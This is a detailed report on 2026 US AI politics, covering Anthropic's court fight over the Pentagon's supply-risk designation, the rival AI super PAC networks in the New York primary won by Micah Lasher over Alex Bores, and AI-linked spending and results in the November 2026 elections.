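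Some employees of rival companies disagreed with their employers' approach. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill" debate among the people who best understood how AI could go catastrophically wrong.

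Four technology trade associations also backed the company, including TechNet, to which Anthropic belonged. They said their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude. They also feared the government could do the same to other companies without "findings or process". The associations had good commercial reasons to say this, whether or not they shared Anthropic's views on weapons or catastrophic risk.

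Investors were split. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and other investors, many with social aims, filed a brief supporting the company.

The libertarian Cato Institute, former military leaders and Catholic theologians supported Anthropic too. Thayer wrote the only outside brief for the government listed on the docket. In the disputes over state AI laws, the trade associations had mostly opposed the safety groups, and Anthropic had taken positions between the two. In this case, much of the organised industry defended Anthropic, the company best known for its caution, because the government was claiming a power it could use against any company in the industry.

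### Mythos, Fable and the export controls

The administration kept dealing with Anthropic during the lawsuits. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News outlets reported at about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use Mythos.

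In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls shut down Mythos for two weeks, and the government lifted them that summer.

There is little evidence that the export controls were further punishment. OpenAI had also delayed a model for the government that month, and the controls addressed a different concern from the Pentagon's. The Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier, while export controls limit foreign access to technology that the government considers powerful or sensitive.

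In September, the administration was still "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The official reaffirmed the blacklist in response to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, challenging the section 3252 designation in California and the section 4713 designation in Washington. It feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence-related customers and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns.

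In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to use other AI suppliers (Lin 2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The United States had gone to war with Iran at the end of February, and the judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a conflict. They described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

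Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it could not access models the Pentagon had installed, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before installing it. The government now argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

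The District Court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. The court also found that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252 and that the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin thought Michael's email of 4 March supported this reading, because officials seemed ready to make a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

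On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk under the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Lin was a Biden appointee (Breaking Defense, 2026). But Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

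At the same hearing, Katsas had worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every advanced AI model, so they give other suppliers reason to worry. CCIA, one of the trade associations that had backed Anthropic, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. The ruling did not revive Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott, which were at issue only in California.

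Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse's article appeared. The Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic's products.

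## The New York congressional primary and the two super PAC networks, 2025 to June 2026

On 23 June 2026 Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation, spent about $8 million attacking him. Its rival, Public First, spent about $13 million supporting him, and smaller groups added several million. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. Three weeks before the vote, OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future, although OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors.

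### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its backers promised more than $100 million. It said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as politicians who supported those policies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). It wanted one national set of AI rules instead of different rules in each state.

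The network has a leader from each party. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs a Republican consulting firm.

Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future copied its method. Fairshake raised a very large fund and made sure politicians knew about it. It spent heavily against a few critics of crypto, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. It also spent smaller amounts supporting friendly candidates in both parties, most of whom were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that this support rewards loyalty and produces an impressive win rate, which makes other politicians more afraid of the group. After the 2024 elections, Congress passed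 a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency.

CNBC found that by early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost. That record should also be read cautiously, because AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win without help.

The main committee passes money to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $10 million between April and June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) in the same network, does not disclose its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million by spring 2026 on advertisements supporting federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

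Leading the Future said that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. That figure seems to have included pledges, because its main super PAC had reported receipts of only $75.8 million by 30 June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each, half of what they had committed, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. These four had therefore supplied nearly all of the main super PAC's money. The network's other backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

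### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Carson wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would destroy them if they took up AI policy. He told NOTUS (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*) that he could beat $100 million with $50 million because most voters agreed with his side.

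Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at the centre of the network. It has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third, called Public First, can support either. On 30 June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

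Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI was improving very quickly, that people could misuse it, and that AI systems might take harmful actions outside their users' control. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards while few organisations worked for them. It wanted four things:

- rules requiring developers of the most powerful models to be open about how they manage risks
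- a federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards
- controls on exports of AI chips
- targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks

Most reporters assumed the money was for elections, and a Bloomberg Government headline called it a pledge to candidates. In April, Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring federal contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic, which had military contracts, then disclosed that it had restricted the gift so it could not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports, which made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was.

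Under that restriction, the February gift should not have paid for any advertisements for Bores, but it could still have helped him indirectly. Tax rules generally keep a 501(c)(4)'s election work below half of its spending, so a large gift for public education lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Anthropic's staff gave money without this restriction. By the end of June they had given the Public First super PAC about $3.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile by a project critical of industry lobbying. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May, and Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, gave $400,000. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, when that PAC was spending heavily on Bores, so money from Anthropic's leaders and researchers probably helped pay for advertisements for him.

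Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, again for purposes other than elections. By then, Anthropic (2026) had written that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should have a way to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. This proposal is closer to a licensing system than the disclosure rules Anthropic had supported in 2025, so it is more open to the charge of regulatory capture.

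### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores was a 35-year-old state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed his RAISE Act. Jerry Nadler, first elected to the House in 1992, announced his retirement that September, and Bores entered the race to replace him in New York's 12th district.

The district is so Democratic that the primary would effectively choose the next member. Many journalists also live there and were sure to notice the contest. In November, Leading the Future made Bores its first target, as Bellan (2025) reported in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The super PAC called the RAISE Act an example of the "uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that it said would help China win the AI race.

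Adam Billen of Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored California's AI safety bills, thought the network's real audience was other legislators. He told Politico, for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), that it wanted to frighten them "into submission". Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who worked on technology bills, called the pressure "terrifying" but said it had also brought like-minded legislators closer together.

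Vlasto described the aim differently, saying he wanted to present Bores as an outlier from the "doomer" camp, which he associated with effective altruism. Bores's fundraising gave this some basis. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised about $420,000 from donors connected with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. An appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, praised him for fighting for AI safety before it was a prominent political issue. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, so these donors had good reason to support him, and their gifts are not evidence that they directed him.

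In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version of the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future later endorsed. The network still opposed Bores because he had wanted the stronger version, according to CNBC. That position is consistent, but the network spent most of its $8 million against Bores after getting much of what it wanted from the law.

### The advertisements

The first advertisement, in December, was about AI. It claimed that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and cost New York jobs. It also referred to effective altruists who had attended a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted for Hochul, then showed Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit.

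Six weeks after the first advertisement, Leading the Future shifted its advertising to immigration. Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analysis company with a contract from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the new advertisement, the network said he had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars" by building and selling technology for ICE. Immigration raids were then leading the news, and many of the district's Democrats despised ICE. The network had spent $1 million on the Palantir attack by mid-February, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

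Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because he objected to it. He sent Leading the Future a legal demand to stop. The advertisement did not mention that Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto defended the choice of subject, saying the network would run whatever campaign was "most effective".

Public First entered the race in February with $450,000, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The group said in its first advertisement that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat because Bores had stood up to them.

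Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, published a week before the vote, Bores (2026) called the spending "a credential". He argued that if he lost, politicians everywhere would avoid AI, and that if he won, they would know they could survive the industry's spending.

### The money and the polls

Nearly two-thirds of the spending for and against Bores came in the last three weeks of the race. By 4 June, the groups supporting him had spent $5.5 million and Think Big had spent $4.2 million against him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The final totals were more than $19 million for him and about $8.2 million against.

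Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million on Bores, more than half of what the Public First network had spent by then. Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported only Bores, spent about $2.5 million. Its largest donor at the end of March was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, who had given $290,000, according to Transformer. Another super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent nearly $2 million by the eve of the primary. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, launched it. Some of the money on Bores's side therefore came from the crypto industry, whose model the opposing network had followed.

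The polls disagreed in March, but by May the race was between Lasher and Bores.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | George Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway's campaign, March | 11% | not reported | 25% | not reported |
| Emerson College, May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 9% |
| Siena for AARP, voters aged 50 and over, 27 May to 1 June | 21% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

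The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Each network gave Transformer a poll that supported its account of the race, and a group that pays for several polls can choose which to release. The later figures come from Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026) and from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which commissioned the Siena survey.

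Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second of eight candidates, a few thousand votes behind.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He was a former aide to Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Lasher was already a strong favourite in prediction markets in March, when Leading the Future's poll had him at 6%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack advertisements worked.

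Carrick Flynn, the Oregon candidate whom Bankman-Fried's groups backed in 2022, also came second in an open Democratic primary, with about half the winner's votes. Bores, who had represented part of the district since 2023, did much better, but even with more money behind him, he lost to a rival who had the retiring member's support.

### Who gained from the race?

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought that Public First's allies were trying to explain away a defeat. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico in *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Leading the Future had promised to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. Other politicians might reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety bill would draw millions of dollars in attacks against them.

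But there was little sign that those politicians had become more cautious, as they should have if deterrence worked. Lasher supported a moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. These examples do not rule out some deterrence, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce.

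Leading the Future reacted to the result with restraint. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) argued in October that the New York race had forced the industry to keep a lower profile. The two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million in all primaries. In November, Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

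Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The polls support this only loosely. In March, after nearly $2 million of attacks, two of the three polls still had him at 11%. He was level with Lasher by May, before his supporters had spent most of their money, but by then voters had also seen several million dollars of advertising on both sides. The polls cannot show how much of his rise came from the attacks and how much from his own campaign or the advertisements praising him.

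There is better evidence that the attacks helped his side raise money. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000, said that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular". Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. He had an interest in saying so, but his allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one in this race.

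Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, concluded that neither side had got much for its money. Leading the Future had helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but another had won. Public First had failed to elect a champion who would make other candidates feel safe. Kovacevich also doubted that voters cared enough about AI for either strategy to work, and Rogelberg cited a survey in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. Rogelberg's account of the primary itself is the most convincing, but it leaves out the money that Public First raised and the damage to Leading the Future's reputation, both of which made it harder for the industry to frighten the next candidate.

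### OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future

By spring 2026 some OpenAI employees were unhappy with their president's political spending and objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have shielded developers of the most advanced AI from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future.

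On 1 June 2026 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. It also said that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

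Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had described the relationship differently. On 3 May he texted a Transformer reporter that four entities were funding his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and Moffatt. Transformer also reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the network and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had picked Vlasto.

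Both organisations denied that OpenAI had given any money. OpenAI said that Lehane had advised at the start but had no current involvement, and that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. The Brockmans' money could also have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future, which funds it. Build American AI does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check who gave money. Leamer's messages are good evidence that someone in the network saw OpenAI as a funder, but they do not prove that the company paid. The clearer weakness in OpenAI's statement is that it left out Lehane's part in creating the network.

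Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous accounts on X. The Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, had helped expose the accounts.

OpenAI was also moving away from Andreessen Horowitz on policy. It dropped its support for the liability bill and instead endorsed SB 315, which Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Like the laws in California and New York, SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It also requires an annual independent audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed in 2024, would have required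 annual audits too. OpenAI now wanted a federal law based on the three state laws.

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. But few such start-ups can afford to train the most advanced models. Kudon also said that Illinois had departed from the framework the three states were supposed to share. This is a stronger objection, because the industry's main complaint about state laws is that they differ.

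Leading the Future had donors on both sides of this disagreement. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature passed it, and Leading the Future spoke well of the RAISE Act while still spending against Bores. Carson said pressure from Public First had made OpenAI distance itself from the network. Transformer's account gives more weight to OpenAI's employees, who had pressed the company directly a few weeks before it published the statement.

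### OpenAI staff fund the other side

Some of those employees also gave money to the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC opposing Leading the Future. Democratic organisers launched it on 18 June with support from technology workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The group supports stricter safety rules and workers' rights, and its first contest was the New York primary. It hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections but had reported about $742,000 by the end of June.

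Fearn reported in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. He said that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Jason Wolfe, a researcher who had publicly welcomed OpenAI's June statement, was among those who gave $5,000.

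The gifts make it hard to treat the contest as one company against another, although they were tiny next to the Brockmans' $25 million and came from seven people, a very small share of OpenAI's staff. By early June, OpenAI employees had also given Bores $57,500 directly, compared with $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

### Criticism of Public First

Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more open but does not say who pays for most of its own work. By April its 501(c)(4) had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer argued in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that this money came from donors the public cannot identify, because Anthropic's restricted gift could not have supplied it. Between April and June the 501(c)(4) sent Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more. Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, name their donors.

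Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Its spokesman said that it was giving the public a voice in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy", which does not answer the criticism. Cohen, whose own gift is public, said that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that lists transparency as its first priority. Carson did tell CNBC that the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

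Leading the Future has transparency problems too. Build American AI does not disclose its donors, and Leading the Future took $100,000 from a separate entity linked to Perplexity, which could not lawfully have given the money itself because it is a government contractor. A complaint also accused Think Big and American Mission of routing over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies to hide who received it.

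Critics also say that Public First presents one company's interests as the public's. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as Public First's main funder and cites critics who think the policies the group supports would help Anthropic's business. Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides both drown out ordinary voters, whatever rules each side favours.

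Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, but its first gift of $20 million was only a quarter of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June. The company answers that the policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Public First could largely settle the question by naming the donors of the other $60 million.

Critics of both networks also object that their advertisements often avoid AI. Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that never mentioned AI. Public First defended Bores over his work at Palantir. According to Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, Carson replied that voters' worries about the cost of living are inseparable from technology policy, because people want to know whether the economy works for them or only for technology billionaires. That is a reasonable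 argument for talking about prices and jobs, but a weaker one for campaigning on a candidate's former employer, although Leading the Future had raised that subject first.

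## AI money in the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Leading the Future's candidates lost close races for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two populist groups spent the autumn attacking candidates, all of whom lost. The national swing to the Democrats explains most of these results, so they are poor evidence of what the money achieved.

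### What the networks spent

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but were far more cautious afterwards. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). According to Stan, it ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

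Sledge thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future had enough unspent money to enter more close races, which supports this explanation. But backing safe candidates was also part of the method it had copied from the crypto industry, so it may have planned to do so anyway.

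Public First's general-election total is less clear, but it was roughly $18 million at most. AI super PACs together spent about $79 million over the whole cycle. Subtracting the two networks' primary spending and Leading the Future's $10 million leaves about $18 million, which also includes everything smaller AI groups spent all year.

These are small sums for a national election. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, spent about $471 million, more than $170 million of it in the last three weeks, according to Greenwood's *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (2026).

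### Why the published totals differ

*The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics by Gage (2026), gives the lowest total in circulation, $72.3 million. That total covers independent expenditures up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Gage took the figures from Transformer's tracker, which follows "a curated set of PACs" and uses only federal filings (*About This Tracker*).

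The $79 million figure comes from White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. It also counts independent expenditures, but it uses a separate tracker and covers 68 House and Senate seats. White's figure is higher even though it stops three days earlier, so the gap probably comes from which committees each tracker includes rather than late spending.

White calculated that $50.2 million of the total helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. More than $21 million went into the New York Democratic primary between Alex Bores and his rivals, so the gap doesn't show that AI groups preferred Democrats by that margin in November.

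Another published total, about $110 million, is well above either tracker's, so it presumably covers more groups or more kinds of payment. If it includes transfers between PACs, for example, it counts some money twice. Leading the Future gave $10 million to Think Big, its Democratic arm, in the spring, and that money would be counted once as a transfer and again when Think Big bought advertisements.

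Super PACs were due to file fuller reports with the FEC on 3 December. These reports matter more for identifying donors than for totalling spending, because the FEC already had reports of the large expenditures. For example, Building the Future, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network, spent $2.51 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. On 1 December Transformer listed no income for the group, because the latest figures ran only to 30 September.

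### How the candidates did

The table gives results for some of the races with available spending figures. It draws on Gage, Stan and a post-election tally by White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Reported spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $3.2 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
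| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Colorado's 8th district | Public First | $600,000, against the opponent | Won |
| Rhett Marques (Republican) | Alabama's 2nd district | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
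| Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

South Carolina was Leading the Future's largest general-election bet. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Gage found that the network had spent a total of $3.2 million on Graham according to federal records, but $4.8 million according to press reports. White counted nearly $4.1 million, including spending on Graham's primary runoff.

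Gage wrote that the industry's network, Leading the Future, lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is slightly too harsh in North Carolina, where the spending that White recorded was for Buckhout's primary, which she won. It is also hard to reconcile with the result in Florida's 25th district, which Gage lists separately from the network's wins in safe seats. Leading the Future backed the winner there, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, while the safety network, Public First, backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

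Other winning Democrats supported by Public First included Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Wiener wrote California's two AI safety bills and took over the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the first of them. His victory matters more for policy than the overall count of wins and losses because it puts an experienced author of AI legislation in Congress. It is weak evidence of the power of Public First's money in November, because San Francisco reliably elects Democrats.

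The Republicans Public First supported did badly. Marques and Singer lost, as did Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Public First backs candidates of both parties because it wants AI safeguards to have bipartisan support, and these defeats left it with fewer Republican allies than it had spent money to elect.

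A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans for the Senate and fared no better. It spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and all three lost. In Kansas it supported Senator Roger Marshall, who also lost, and bought an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

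Most of the networks' advertising revealed little to voters about the networks' views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Voters who supported either man because of these advertisements were not endorsing light regulation of AI.

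### The groups that attacked candidates

Gage calls Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Unions of teachers and professors help fund Guardrails Alliance, which had joined the fight against Leading the Future in New York.

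Tomorrow Together attacked six Republicans: Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and four members of the House, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan. Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates in the general election: Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. All of the candidates on both lists lost, which gave the two groups a combined record of 11 out of 11, counting Husted twice.

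That record counts Husted twice, so the groups opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans. It also leaves out primaries. White lists a small AI-focused PAC as spending $35,000 against Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary that he was leading by 15 to 20 points. The PAC's registration number is that of Guardrails Alliance. Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Koh.

### Why win rates say little about influence

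Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. NBC projected that they would hold at least 258, their most since 1993, and they also took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including those in Kansas and South Carolina, according to Friedman (2026) in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. In such a year, any group that opposes Republicans in close races will have a good record.

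Suppose that a group runs advertisements against six Republicans who are already on course to lose by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percentage points, and the advertisements widen each loss by half a point. All six lose and the group announces a 100% win rate, although it changed none of the results. In a good year for Republicans, the same six might have been on course to win by those margins. The group's win rate would then have been zero, even if its advertisements had been just as effective.

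The defeat of all ten targets is also less impressive given the national swing. If each race had been a coin toss, the chance of all ten losing would have been 1 in 1,024. If the swing gave each target a 90% chance of losing, the chance would have been about 35%, assuming the races were independent. They were not independent, because the same national mood affected them all, and this made a clean sweep even more likely.

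The parties' own super PACs provide a comparison. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent $281.5 million in races with known results, all of it on the winning side. The Republican SLF PAC spent $345.1 million, only 3% of it on the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). The gap probably reflects a good year for Democrats more than any difference in the quality of the groups' advertisements.

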